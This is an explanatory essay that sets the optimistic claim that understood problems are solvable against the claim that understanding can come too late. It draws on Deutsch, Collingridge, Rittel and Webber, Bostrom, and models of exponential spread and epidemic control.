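# Can humanity solve a problem once it understands it, and can understanding come too late?

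## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Whether people can solve every problem they understand is a question partly for philosophy and partly for the study of risk. Optimists say they can. They argue that ignorance keeps a problem going, and that once people know what causes it, how large it is and what would remove it, they only have to do the work. The usual objection is that a problem may become too large to fix while people are still finding out how large it is. People now raise that worry about climate change and the spread of capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

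The optimists' view, here called the solvability claim, is that people can solve any problem they fully understand. In *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible*, the Oxford physicist David Deutsch (2007) answered the question in his title with "They always are", because the laws of physics contain no rule that halts human improvement at some fixed point. His one-line version, *Deutsch's Law*, appears on Edge, a website that publishes short pieces by scientists. It states that every interesting problem is soluble and that inherently insoluble problems are boring. Deutsch tries to stop people from making this law true by definition by calling any insoluble problem boring. He adds a further corollary that, in the long run, the line between interesting and boring is a matter of objective fact and not of taste. The law still sets no deadline, so it would hold even if people solved a problem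 a thousand years after the damage was complete.

The objection, or lateness claim, is that some problems become unsolvable before anyone knows how large they are. Niccolò Machiavelli gave an early version in *The Prince*, written around 1513. He reported physicians' view that hectic fever is easy to cure but hard to detect at first, and later becomes easy to detect but hard to cure. He thought the same was true of affairs of state, where no remedy remains by the time everyone can see the evil. David Collingridge applied the idea to technology in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. According to the passage quoted in the technology-policy blog post *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and by the time people discover the bad ones,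 change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming". The law review essay *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that this happens because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it emerge and obstruct control.

Collingridge's wording is milder than Machiavelli's. He describes change as slow and expensive, but someone rich or desperate enough may still make it. Only Machiavelli's case, where no remedy remains, could contradict the optimists.

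The two claims can both be true. The solvability claim is that people can solve a problem if they fully understand it. The lateness claim is only that full understanding sometimes arrives too late. Similarly, one can believe that a fire brigade could put out any fire it reached early enough, and also that it reaches some fires late.

Whether the two claims are compatible depends on the definition of full understanding. Here it means knowing a problem's cause, its magnitude and at least one remedy that would work. Once no remedy would work any longer, nobody can fully understand the problem in this sense, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that people can solve whatever they fully understand. If the definition left out the remedy, the two claims would conflict, because people can know the cause and size of a problem they can no longer solve. Including the remedy makes the solvability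 claim less comforting, because full understanding can itself become impossible.

### What "understanding" and "solving" can mean

Suppose a pipe cracks in a house and water begins to fill the basement. The owner may know that the problem exists, because she hears dripping. She may know its cause, which is the crack, or its magnitude, which is how fast the water rises. Or she may know a remedy, such as having a plumber shut off the mains. She can know any of these without the others. People often know that something is wrong long before they know how wrong, and they sometimes have a remedy that works but don't know why it does.

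Recognition is the point at which those able to act accept that a problem exists and roughly how large it is. A warning comes earlier and may have no effect, as when a neighbour hears water and knocks on the door. An owner who believes she has a slow drip when the basement is filling fast knows about the leak but has not recognised the problem, so she will book the plumber for next week. Recognition is also less than full understanding, because people may still need time to find the cause and the remedy.

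"Solving" is equally loose and covers four different goals. Prevention means the harm never happens, and reversal means undoing it. Containment means stopping a problem from spreading further without removing it. Adaptation means reducing the harm a problem does while the problem remains.

Specialists in infectious disease have had to distinguish such goals for practical reasons, and *Towards the endgame and beyond*, an article on eliminating diseases, defines them. Eradication is the permanent reduction of an infection to zero worldwide through deliberate effort, with no further risk of reintroduction. Elimination is zero cases in a defined area, where people may have to keep working to stop the infection from returning. Control is a reduction to a locally acceptable level that takes continued measures to maintain. Eradication is a reversal that needs no further work, while control is closer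 to containment. Governments have to keep paying for control indefinitely, and if one stops, a problem it had counted as solved can return.

It can be too late to prevent a problem but still possible to adapt to it, so the question "is it too late?" cannot be answered without specifying what it might be too late to do.

### The timing condition

Response time is the time from recognition until a remedy takes effect, including research, agreement and deployment. Closing time is the moment after which nobody can reach a stated goal by any available means. People can reach the goal only if

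recognition + response time < closing time

where recognition and closing time are dates and response time is a duration. This is the timing condition. Each goal has its own closing time, and usually its own response time too, so a problem with four goals has four such inequalities.

In the basement example, the pipe cracks at hour 0 and the water rises 10 centimetres an hour. The boiler stands 60 centimetres above the floor, so the water must stop by hour 6 to keep it dry. The plumber needs 4 hours to arrive and shut off the mains. If the owner recognises the leak at hour 1, the water stops at hour 5 and the boiler stays dry. If she recognises it at hour 3, the water stops at hour 7, an hour after it reaches the boiler.

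The last useful moment for recognition comes just before hour 2, when the water is a little under 20 centimetres deep. The boiler stays dry and working for another four hours, but it can no longer be saved. The gap between the last useful moment and the first visible damage is as long as the response time, so slow remedies are dangerous even for people who watch closely.

At hour 3 the owner may know the cause of the leak, its rate and the plumber's telephone number, but none of this is a remedy for the boiler. Other goals can still be met. The ceiling is 200 centimetres up, so the water can be contained in the basement until hour 20, and the plumber will finish at hour 7. A pump can then remove the water, and electric heaters will keep the household warm through the week.

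The owner could also have met the condition for the boiler without noticing the leak any sooner. If she had known where the valve was and could have shut it within 1 hour, recognising the leak at hour 4 would have been early enough. If she had put the boiler on a plinth 20 centimetres higher, the closing time would have moved to hour 8, and the plumber who arrived at hour 7 would have been in time to save it. An owner can do both before any pipe cracks.

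Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) published a version of this condition in *Climate tipping points*. They define an emergency as risk multiplied by urgency. Risk is probability times damage. Urgency is the reaction time to an alert divided by the intervention time left, and when that ratio exceeds 1, they write, "we have lost control". In the basement, the ratio is 4/5 at hour 1 and 4/3 at hour 3. The ratio and the inequality agree wherever both apply, but the ratio cannot be used if recognition comes at or after the closing time, because the time left is then zero or negative. Lenton and colleagues also treat the goals separately, allowing that it may be too late to prevent some climate tipping while people can still influence how fast the damage accumulates.

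Response time has to mean the time people would need if they set about the task, including an ordinary amount of bargaining. A looser definition would make the timing condition trivial, because every failure could count as a failure of timing. If people recognised a problem years before the closing time but quarrelled until it had passed, one could say afterwards that their response time was too long. One can estimate response time from how long similar groups took over similar remedies. The line between slow agreement and no agreement is blurred, though, and in real cases it will be in dispute.

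### Irreversibility

A closing time can pass without anything irreversible happening. The closing time for prevention is when the harm occurs, even if someone repairs the harm the next morning. When a harm is irreversible, people may still be able to contain it or adapt to it.

"Irreversible" can mean several things. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time is linear. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, for example, never gets the afternoon back. For *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) examined 91 articles in which irreversibility, reversibility or both played a substantial part, and found no explicit definition in 74.7% of them. The paper distinguishes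 a categorical sense, in which no reversal is possible, as with extinction, from a relative sense, in which a change is irreversible over some period that people care about.

The relative sense is the official one in climate science. The *Annex I Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the timescale of interest. The glossary leaves the choice of timescale open, and that choice can determine whether a change counts as irreversible. Two of the articles that Buhr and colleagues reviewed separate a political horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical horizon of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

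Natural recovery is also too narrow a test for problems that people might repair on purpose. A basement without a drain may stay flooded for months, but a pump can empty it in a day. If deliberate repair counts, its cost matters too. Buhr and colleagues note that calling a change irreversible sometimes means deciding that reversing it would cost too much. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, and also when something can be done but is not enough.

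Here, a change is irreversible if people cannot undo it within the time that matters to those affected, at any price they could pay. By this standard, the flooding in the basement is reversible, but the loss of a box of photographs left on the floor is not if there are no copies. Whether damage to the boiler is reversible depends on the owner's savings, so the same damage can be irreversible for one household and a nuisance for the household next door. This difference matches how losses actually affect people.

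Irreversibility also makes it riskier to wait for better knowledge. Sunstein contrasts a policy of "wait and learn" with one of "act, then learn". Waiting is often sensible if people can undo whatever happens in the meantime, but if they cannot, the knowledge may come too late for them to act on it.

### Four outcomes

Each claim has a simple version that is stronger and easier to test. The simple solvability claim is that people who understand a problem in time do solve it. The simple lateness claim is that people who recognise a problem late cannot solve it.

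Testing the two claims against real cases requires a definition of "late" that does not depend on the outcome. If "late" meant after the problem could no longer be solved, no problem recognized late could ever count as solved. A workable rule is to call recognition late if it came after serious harm could no longer be prevented, and to call the problem solved if people still went on to reverse or contain it. Adaptation alone is a weak reason to call a problem solved, because nearly every problem that people survived would then qualify.

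| Recognition | Result | Counts against the simple solvability claim? | Counts against the simple lateness claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In time | Solved | No | No |
| In time | Unsolved | Yes, if people knew a remedy that would work | No |
| Late | Solved | No | Yes |
| Late | Unsolved | No | No |

When people recognise a problem in time and solve it, the result is what an optimist expects, and it does not count against a pessimist about lateness, who makes no prediction about such cases. Pessimists favour examples of late failure, but an optimist can reply that understanding did not come in time. A late failure supports the careful lateness claim only where there is good reason to think that earlier recognition would have been enough, since the same people might have neglected the problem even with decades to act.

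The optimist has more trouble explaining cases where people understood a problem in time to solve it but didn't. The optimist can still say that they *could* have solved it and chose not to. This defends the claim that humanity can solve the problems it understands, but makes the claim useless for predicting what people will do about the next one.

Similarly, late successes refute the claim that late recognition is always fatal, but not the more careful claim that understanding can come too late for some problems. They also raise the useful question of what still made success possible. Perhaps the harm was reversible after all, or the response was much quicker than anyone expected.

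### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophers can work out whether the claims are consistent and what else a person who holds each one must accept, but they can't establish dates by argument alone. Researchers can use a mathematical model to calculate which combinations of growth and delay put a goal out of reach, though the answer is only as accurate as the growth rate and delay they enter. Experimenters can isolate the step from recognition to response by telling volunteers exactly how large a danger is and watching whether they act, but the stakes are far lower than in a real disaster.

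A single well-documented historical case is enough to refute a claim that something "never" or "always" happens. Historians can often date when people recognized a problem and when they responded. The closing time is harder to date, especially for problems that people solved in time. In those cases it never arrived, and nobody can say for certain when it would have. Comparing many cases gives some idea of how common each outcome is if the sample is fair. It may well not be, because problems that nobody noticed leave few records, and problems that people prevented early can look in hindsight as if they were never serious.

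Climate scientists use measurement and simulation to estimate closing times in advance, but they have no second planet on which to check their estimates. The record for AI systems covers only a few years, but it includes the dates of releases and incidents, so we can measure how long people took to notice a fault and how long they then took to respond.

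## Philosophical arguments that understanding is enough, or comes too late

### Deutsch's argument that problems are soluble

Deutsch's claim that solutions always exist rests on an argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. It concerns physical transformations, such as turning a sick person into a healthy one. The steps are roughly these:

1. Either the laws of nature forbid a transformation, or people can bring it about given the right knowledge.
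2. Nothing that the laws forbid is necessarily an evil. Nobody can foretell future discoveries, for example, but people can make progress without doing so.
3. There is no fundamental limit to the knowledge people can create.
4. So people could remove any evil if they knew how, and evils persist because people don't know enough.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. The notes *All Problems Are Solvable* defend that step in words they credit to the writer Sam Harris, in conversation with Deutsch. If something stayed out of reach even for people with complete knowledge, that would be a regularity of nature, which the laws of nature could explain. So nothing can be both permitted by those laws and permanently out of reach. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) defines "possible" more exactly. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately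 something could perform it or how well it could retain the ability to do so. The definition includes no deadline, and a task can be possible even if nobody ever performs it.

For the third step, Deutsch (2005) argues that creating knowledge takes matter, energy and evidence. He says that even a cube of intergalactic space the size of the solar system holds about a million tons of matter, enough for a space station full of scientists. A polluted Earth has far more, so he concludes that people lack knowledge rather than resources. This is a good reason to think that research need never run out of raw material, but it gives little indication of how fast research will go.

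### What Deutsch says about time

Deutsch allows for deadlines. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage from the book's ninth chapter, he writes that when people try to improve things and fail, it is "always because we did not know enough, in time". He also gives a version of the first step with a time limit, in which people have a fixed period and fixed means for removing an evil, and either physics rules out success on those terms or some method would achieve it.

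In the flooded basement, an owner who recognises the leak at hour 3 loses the boiler at hour 6, before the plumber has finished. Saving the boiler is physically possible until hour 6, because someone who knew where the valve was could shut it. Deutsch would rightly say that the owner failed for lack of knowledge, but that knowledge helps her only if she can find the valve within those three hours.

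If there is a time limit, the argument allows a problem to become insoluble while people are still learning about it, which is the careful version of the claim that understanding can come too late. Deutsch also admits one kind of permanent loss. He thinks medicine could in principle cure any disease except brain damage that has destroyed the knowledge making up the patient's personality. A later doctor would have nothing to restore it from. The same reasoning seems to apply to the photographs in the basement, and to a language that died out before anyone recorded it.

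In his talk, Deutsch said that the vast majority of species and civilisations that ever existed are gone, and that human survival depends on creating the relevant knowledge in time. His example was global warming. Speaking as a layman, he said it was already too late to avoid a disaster, and most likely had been before anyone knew about the problem. He was using "too late" loosely, because he counted the cost of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty limiting emissions, as a disaster itself. He concluded that people can't avoid problems they don't foresee, so they need to be good at fixing them afterwards.

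Deutsch still held this view in a later interview with Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*. He ranked geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) first among responses to climate change, reducing the effects of climate on people second, and cutting emissions third. So when prevention is no longer possible, he turns to reversal and adaptation. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that understanding can come too late, as long as reversal or adaptation is still possible.

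Deutsch's confidence about what people can do before a deadline is harder to justify. He retells a story about a condemned prisoner who gains a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. The prisoner might escape, learn a conjuring trick or persuade the king to change the law. Deutsch says the list of possibilities is infinite and that only one has to come true, even if each is unlikely. But the prisoner can still be likely to die. If the chances are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, they add up to only 2%. Deutsch doesn't think probability applies to future discoveries. Perhaps it doesn't, but then the prisoner has no reason to expect a discovery within the year either.

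### Whether the claim is true by definition

Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises the objection that it seems tautological to say people can solve a problem if they know how. It replies that Deutsch is actually claiming that nothing except the laws of physics prevents people from gaining the knowledge they need. Unlike a tautology, this claim could be false.

This defends Deutsch, but it doesn't help the solvability claim, because full understanding includes knowing a remedy that would work. If "would work" means that these particular people could carry out the remedy with the money and time they have, the claim is true by definition. If it means only that the remedy would work if someone carried it out, the claim is sometimes false. A coastal town may know that a sea wall would stop the next flood but be unable to pay for one. Deutsch accepts that people can know in theory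 how to eliminate an evil without yet having the time or wealth to do it.

A town that can afford the wall and doesn't build it is a harder case. Deutsch would probably blame ignorance here too, since he told Horgan that war is an evil and that all evils are due to lack of knowledge. On this view, the townspeople don't know how to reach agreement. That may be true, but it makes "understanding a problem" include knowing how to get everyone to cooperate. Any unsolved problem would then count as not fully understood, so no example could disprove the claim that understanding is enough.

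The claim stays testable if a known remedy is defined more narrowly, as something people could describe and cost before they act. For the sea wall, this means a design, a price and a building schedule, whether or not the townspeople vote for it. If a town had the design and the money and still flooded, that would be evidence that understanding is not enough.

### Problems that people understand only by trying to solve them

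In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) denied that people first understand a public policy problem and then solve it, which has been an assumption of the argument so far. Rittel and Webber, professors of design and city planning at Berkeley, distinguished "tame" problems from "wicked" ones, meaning tricky or malignant rather than morally bad. Solving an equation and finding checkmate in five moves are tame problems, because the task is clear and so is whether someone has done it. They thought nearly all public policy issues were wicked, from where to put a freeway to how to confront crime.

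On their account, wicked problems have at least ten distinguishing properties, the first being that they have no definitive formulation. Their example is poverty. If poverty means low income, the cause may be a weak economy or a lack of skills among workers. If workers lack skills, the problem may lie in the schools. Poor health may also be keeping people out of work, in which case planners should look at the health services. Each diagnosis points to a remedy, and planners can't tell which facts to collect until they have a remedy in mind. To describe the problem completely in advance, they would need a list of every conceivable solution.

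Mistakes also leave lasting effects. *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) includes "no opportunity to learn by trial and error" among the features that Rittel and Webber identified. A city can't build a freeway just to see how it works out. By the time the traffic shows that the route was wrong, families have moved away and shops have closed. If the city then tears up the road, it has a different problem from the one it started with.

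This matters for the timing condition because response time may have to cover several attempts. Suppose a town needs three attempts to find a policy that works, and each takes six years to introduce and judge. Its response time is 18 years, so it would fail if it recognised the problem 15 years before the closing time, even though it had time for any one of the attempts. If three similar towns each tried a different policy and shared the results, they could find the right one in six years, and the two towns whose policies failed would need another six to adopt it. But if each attempt changes the problem, the lessons may not carry over.

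Rittel and Webber probably overstate how much of public life is like this. They praise earlier professionals for paving the streets, piping clean water into nearly every building and almost ending the "dread diseases". They call these problems relatively easy, partly because people seemed to agree on what was wrong. If so, some of the wickedness comes from disagreement about goals, and people can reduce it by choosing a narrower goal. A city council that can't agree on what causes poverty may still agree that every home should have clean water. Rittel and Webber warn that taming a wicked problem too early can be morally objectionable, and clean water alone doesn't lift a family out of poverty.

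Rittel and Webber also partly agree with Deutsch. They say that people never solve social problems and at best "re-solve" them over and over. Deutsch also thinks that problems are inevitable, because knowledge will always be incomplete. They disagree mainly about values. Rittel and Webber deny that there is an objective definition of equity, or that social policies can be meaningfully correct or false. Deutsch says that his optimism would be false if there were no objective progress in fields such as morality. If Rittel and Webber are right, some policy disputes have no correct answer to discover, so more knowledge might not end them.

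### Problems with a deadline

Rittel and Webber's planners could expect another chance, but Levin and colleagues describe "super wicked" problems, with climate change as the main example, where planners might not get one. Campaigners for universal health care in the United States lost in 1993, regrouped and tried again under President Obama, with a different result. Climate campaigners can regroup too, but greenhouse gases build up in the meantime, and political compromise can't change how the natural world responds to them.

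Four features define the class. Time is running out, the people trying to end the problem also help to cause it, and no central authority is strong enough to deal with it. Partly as a result, policies discount the future irrationally, much as smokers keep smoking despite knowing the risks. In the timing condition, the first feature concerns the closing time, while the other three lengthen the response time.

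Levin and colleagues say that at some point such a problem will be too acute, will have had too much impact, or will be too late to stop or reverse. Only the last of these means that the time for solving it has run out, because a problem can be acute and do great damage while people can still stop it. The four features give good reason to expect a slow response to climate change, but to show that the response will be too slow, one would also need to know how long it will take and which goal it has to meet.

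Their own proposal is to start with policies that gain support over time and that later governments would find hard to undo, as a smoker might pay a friend on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday. This deliberately uses entrenchment, the same process that worried Collingridge when it protects a harmful technology.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge's dilemma, as he put it in 1980, can be set out in five steps:

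1. To prevent a technology's harms, people must know what the harms will be while they can still change the technology.
2. When the technology is new, they can change it easily but can't predict its harms.
3. They find out about the harms only after the technology has come into wide use.
4. By then people and businesses depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.
5. So people lack the knowledge when control is easy, and control is hard by the time they have the knowledge.

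Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma. The first is that a technology has an early phase and a late phase. The second is that people can learn its consequences only in the late phase, and the third is that the people who could steer it early on lose that ability later. They question all three assumptions for modern research, where science and engineering have become hard to separate.

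Even if all three assumptions are roughly right, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Knowledge of the harms grows while the ability to change the technology shrinks, but there may be a period when people have enough of both. If the harms become clear in year 8 and change stays affordable until year 12, people have four years to act, but they have none if change stops being affordable in year 6. Collingridge's premises don't include this timing, so they leave open whether such a period exists.

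Technologies probably vary a great deal in how early their harms can be known and how late they can still be changed. A food company can remove a harmful additive from a recipe within months, even if millions of people eat the product. A country that built its railways to an awkward gauge would have to replace track and trains together, because far more depends on the gauge than on the additive. People can also predict some harms before a technology spreads, for instance by testing an additive on animals. The dilemma is most serious when tests reveal little and many other things quickly come to depend on the technology.

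In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Audley Genus and Andy Stirling argue that Collingridge is still relevant and that people who cite his dilemma have neglected the rest of his work, including his advice to prefer decisions that can be corrected later. Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was a reason to give up. He argued that control becomes harder with time, but many technologies could still be brought under control with great difficulty.

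### Catastrophes that leave no one to learn

Deutsch, Collingridge and the planners all assume that somebody will be left to learn from a mistake. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers risks where this assumption fails. He defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He contrasts these with "endurable" risks, which may cause terrible destruction but leave people able to recover or cope.

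He points out that humanity learned to manage dangers such as epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by going through them many times. Nobody could learn this way from an existential catastrophe, because there would be no survivors or the survivors could never repair the loss. People would therefore have to foresee and prevent it the first time. Toby Ord likewise argues in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that humanity has relied heavily on trial and error to manage risk, and that this can't work for a disaster with no recovery.

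The argument's logic is hard to fault. It rules out learning by suffering the catastrophe and doing better next time. But people can learn about dangers in other ways. Bostrom describes a worry before the first atomic bomb test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, and they didn't need a catastrophe to learn it.

The argument also exposes a weakness in Deutsch's advice. Deutsch says that no precaution can avoid a problem people don't foresee, so their only hope is the ability to put things right afterwards. Bostrom says that people can't put things right after an existential catastrophe. If both are right, people could survive an unforeseen existential catastrophe only by luck, or because something they had built for another purpose happened to protect them. Deutsch might answer that this is a reason to gain knowledge and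 wealth as fast as possible, since both help against dangers nobody has thought of. That seems right for a natural danger such as a nearby supernova, but it is less clear when the new knowledge is itself the source of the danger, as with the atomic bomb.

### Whether smaller failures come first

Bostrom's critics can reply that people rarely meet the worst version of a danger first, and that they can learn from smaller failures of the same kind if those come earlier. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives this some support, with the claim that a disaster killing a substantial portion of humanity is much more likely than one killing everyone. But even if partial disasters were ten times as common as total ones, the first disaster would still be total about one time in eleven.

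Some dangers do have smaller versions. Small asteroids hit the Earth far more often than large ones, so people can study the craters and build telescopes before a large one arrives. Bostrom himself gives the example of Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. It did not affect humans, but it was a warning about what an altered smallpox virus might do.

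Other dangers may have no smaller version. Bostrom mentions speculation that a particle accelerator could tip the vacuum of space into a lower energy state, creating a destructive bubble that expands at the speed of light. He says this seems impossible on the best current theories. If it did happen, even the smallest bubble would keep growing, so there would be no minor incident to learn from.

Nuclear war lies somewhere in between. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 showed what a nuclear weapon does to a city, but not what thousands of them would do to the climate, which Bostrom lists as not well known. People can learn about a large failure from a small one only if both have the same causes, and some effects appear only at a large scale.

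People must also act on the warning. Bostrom notes that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it. So the reply works only if smaller failures come early enough, resemble the large one closely enough and persuade the people in charge to act. The hope that minor accidents with AI will serve as warnings depends on the same three conditions.

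### What the arguments leave to be measured

Deutsch gives a reason to think that a remedy exists for any problem the laws of physics allow people to solve. Comparing how quickly people find remedies with how quickly problems grow requires models and historical records. Rittel and Webber show why finding a remedy may take several attempts. The added time depends on how long each attempt lasts and whether people can run several at once. Levin and colleagues explain why the response to a problem like climate change would be slow, but only climate scientists can estimate how much delay each climate goal allows.

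Collingridge shows that a technology becomes harder to change while people wait to learn its effects. Someone still has to find out, for each technology, when its harms became clear and when it became too hard to change. Bostrom and Ord show that people can't learn from an existential catastrophe by living through one. Whether people would get a smaller warning first depends on the danger. The history of warnings can show how often people act on them.

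## Mathematical models of delay, growth and irreversible choices

In the flooded basement the water rose at a steady rate, so the owner could work out her deadline by division. Weeds, infections and many other problems grow in proportion to their own size, which makes the time left much harder to judge by eye. A model can show how that time depends on how fast the problem grows and the means of responding to it. Other models deal with whether to act now or wait to find out how bad a problem is.

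### Exponential growth against a fixed capacity

Suppose an invasive plant covers S hectares and its area doubles every d years. Local crews can remove an infestation of up to K hectares, but a larger one would spread faster than they could clear it. After t years the plant covers S × 2^(t/d) hectares. Setting this equal to K and solving for t gives

time left = d × log2(K/S)

where log2(K/S) is the number of doublings between the present size and the limit.

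If the plant doubles every year and the crews can remove at most 1,000 hectares, they have about ten years to act if they find it at 1 hectare. If they find it at 500 hectares, they have one year, even though they could still remove twice that area. For about nine of the ten years, the plant covers less than half the area the crews could remove, so anyone who judges the danger by spare capacity will feel safe until almost the end.

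Ten times as many crews would add only about 3.3 years, because the plant's area grows tenfold in 3.3 doublings. Finding the plant at a tenth of the size would gain the same time and probably cost much less. Slowing the spread helps most when it starts early. With the plant doubling every two years, the crews would have twenty years when starting from 1 hectare but only two when starting from 500.

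The town also needs time to respond. If it needs three years to raise money and train crews, it has to recognise the problem before the plant reaches 125 hectares, three doublings short of the limit. If the plant doubled every six months, the town would have to recognise the problem by about 16 hectares.

The limit depends on how fast the plant spreads and how fast crews can clear it. A plant that doubles every year spreads, at any given moment, at a yearly rate of about 69% of its area. At 1,000 hectares that is 693 hectares a year, so crews who clear 693 hectares a year can just hold it there. They would need half a day to remove a 1-hectare infestation, one year to remove 500 hectares and 6.6 years to remove 990. At 990 hectares, a week's delay would let the plant reach 1,003 hectares, and the same crews could then never catch up. At 1 hectare, a week's delay would add only a few minutes'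 work. People who don't know how close they are to the limit therefore can't tell whether a delay will be trivial or decisive.

Errors about size matter for the same reason. If the town believes the plant covers 60 hectares when it covers 240, it will expect to have about four years but will have two.

The result depends on steady doubling. If only 800 hectares of land suit the plant, its spread will slow and stop before the plant reaches the limit. The result also depends on fixed capacity, but an optimist can reasonably reply that people can train more crews and invent better methods while the plant spreads. If capacity doubled every two years, the time left from 1 hectare would be twenty years instead of ten. If it doubled every year, as the plant does, the plant would never reach the limit. The optimist therefore needs capacity to keep growing nearly as fast as the problem, and a single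 large increase would not be enough.

### Epidemics and the timing of symptoms

Disease outbreaks can also outgrow a fixed capacity to respond. In a 2026 review, *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues point out that isolating patients and tracing their contacts may contain an outbreak while cases are few, but may become infeasible once there are more cases than health workers can test or trace. Ebola patients, for example, may outnumber the secure isolation rooms.

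In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) considered a new disease with no vaccine or treatment, where health workers can only isolate people who have symptoms and quarantine the people those patients may have infected. Some outbreaks cannot be controlled this way even from the first case, however many isolation rooms and contact tracers there are, and the paper shows when this happens.

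The model uses two main quantities. R0, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. An outbreak can grow only if R0 is above 1. Theta (θ) is the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or comes from people who never develop any.

One case infects R0 people in total, of whom R0 × θ catch the disease before the patient has symptoms. Even if every patient goes into perfect isolation at the first symptom, those infections have already happened. The outbreak therefore shrinks only if

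R0 × θ < 1

If R0 is 3 and θ is 20%, each case leads to 0.6 new ones under perfect isolation, so 100 cases lead to 60, then 36, and the outbreak dies out. If θ is 50%, each case leads to 1.5 new ones, so 100 cases lead to 150, then 225, even though every sick person is isolated.

Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities for four viruses from published studies. The products below follow from their ranges.

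| Virus | R0 | θ | R0 × θ | Does perfect isolation of the sick suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong; up to 7 in a wider estimate | Under 11% | Under 0.44; under 0.77 if R0 is 7 | Yes |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 2 | Perhaps |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21, with no lower bound | 30 to 50% | Up to 10.5 | Only if R0 is below about 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | 80 to 100% | 0.8 to 5 | Only if R0 is barely above 1 |

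SARS is the easiest of the four to control. The amount of virus in SARS patients seemed to peak 5 to 10 days after they fell ill, so doctors had several days to isolate them before they became most infectious. People with HIV, however, can pass it on for years before they develop AIDS. Fraser and colleagues concluded that tracing AIDS patients' contacts and persuading patients to stop risky behaviour would have done little to control the early pandemic, even though HIV spreads less readily than smallpox.

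The model allows for imperfect isolation. If isolation prevents a share e of the transmission that would otherwise follow the first symptoms, each case leads to R0 × (1 − e + eθ) new ones. For SARS with an R0 of 4 and a θ of 11%, 90% effective isolation reduces this to about 0.8, but 75% effective isolation leaves it at 1.3, and the outbreak keeps growing. For smallpox, even 90% effective isolation isn't enough to guarantee control.

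Contact tracing can help control an outbreak because it reaches infected people before they fall ill. Fraser and colleagues predicted that effective tracing and isolation would readily control smallpox, even at the highest R0 they thought feasible. They expected influenza to be very difficult to control even with 90% quarantining and tracing. Its incubation period is about two days, so tracers would have very little time to find contacts.

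The timing condition applies here to each patient separately. Health workers recognise a case when symptoms appear and then isolate the patient, which prevents only later infections. Any delay before isolation has the same effect as a higher θ. In Hong Kong, the delay between SARS patients falling ill and reaching hospital became much shorter during the outbreak, but it was still two days or more.

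The condition doesn't depend on the number of existing cases, so recognising an outbreak late doesn't in itself make it uncontrollable. If each case leads to 0.44 new ones, 1,000 cases fall to about one in roughly eight rounds of infection, and 100,000 cases do so in about 14. Many more people fall ill in the larger outbreak, and some may die, but it still ends. This supports the optimists if health workers can isolate 100,000 patients. Fraser and colleagues set no limit on isolation beds, but in practice health workers need enough beds and tracers for the cases they have, as well as a low enough R0 × θ.

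The faster an outbreak grows, the sooner it exceeds the capacity of hospital beds and contact tracers. Fraser and colleagues give the doubling time of a growing outbreak as roughly 0.69 × Tg/(R0 − 1), where Tg is the average time between one infection and the next that it causes, and R0 is the average number of people each case infects when no one is immune. For influenza, Tg is about three days. If R0 were 2, cases would double about every two days. If tracers could handle 1,000 cases, the outbreak would reach that limit in about two weeks if they started at 10 cases, but in about two days if they started at 500.

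Fraser and colleagues say that investigators can in principle estimate R0 and θ for a new disease from the first few hundred people infected. People could then learn whether the disease meets the condition, and which measures would work, while the outbreak is still small. But someone must first notice the outbreak. In the simulations in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, containment failed less than 10% of the time if R0 was below 1.5, and the failures came mostly from outbreaks that nobody detected. When detection was timely, containment succeeded in nearly every run, typically after only three infections. These simulations also included closing schools around the first cases, and they covered a much less contagious influenza than the worst that Fraser and colleagues considered.

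The condition on R0 and θ assumes that symptoms are the only sign of infection. Thompson and colleagues note that widespread testing, as in the COVID-19 pandemic, can find infected people who feel well. A high θ is then less of an obstacle. Fraser and colleagues also assumed that everyone in a community was equally likely to catch the disease, but a few events accounted for a large share of SARS cases. Early isolation of the people involved would have prevented far more infections than the average suggests. The model also leaves out factors that make control harder, such as patients who can't afford to stay at home. Thompson and colleagues still consider R0 and θ a useful rule of thumb, which seems fair for a quick judgement about a new disease.

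They also warn that "controllable" can mean several things. In 2022 and 2023, for example, British health authorities aimed to stop the mpox epidemic from growing because they judged that they couldn't eliminate the disease locally in the time available.

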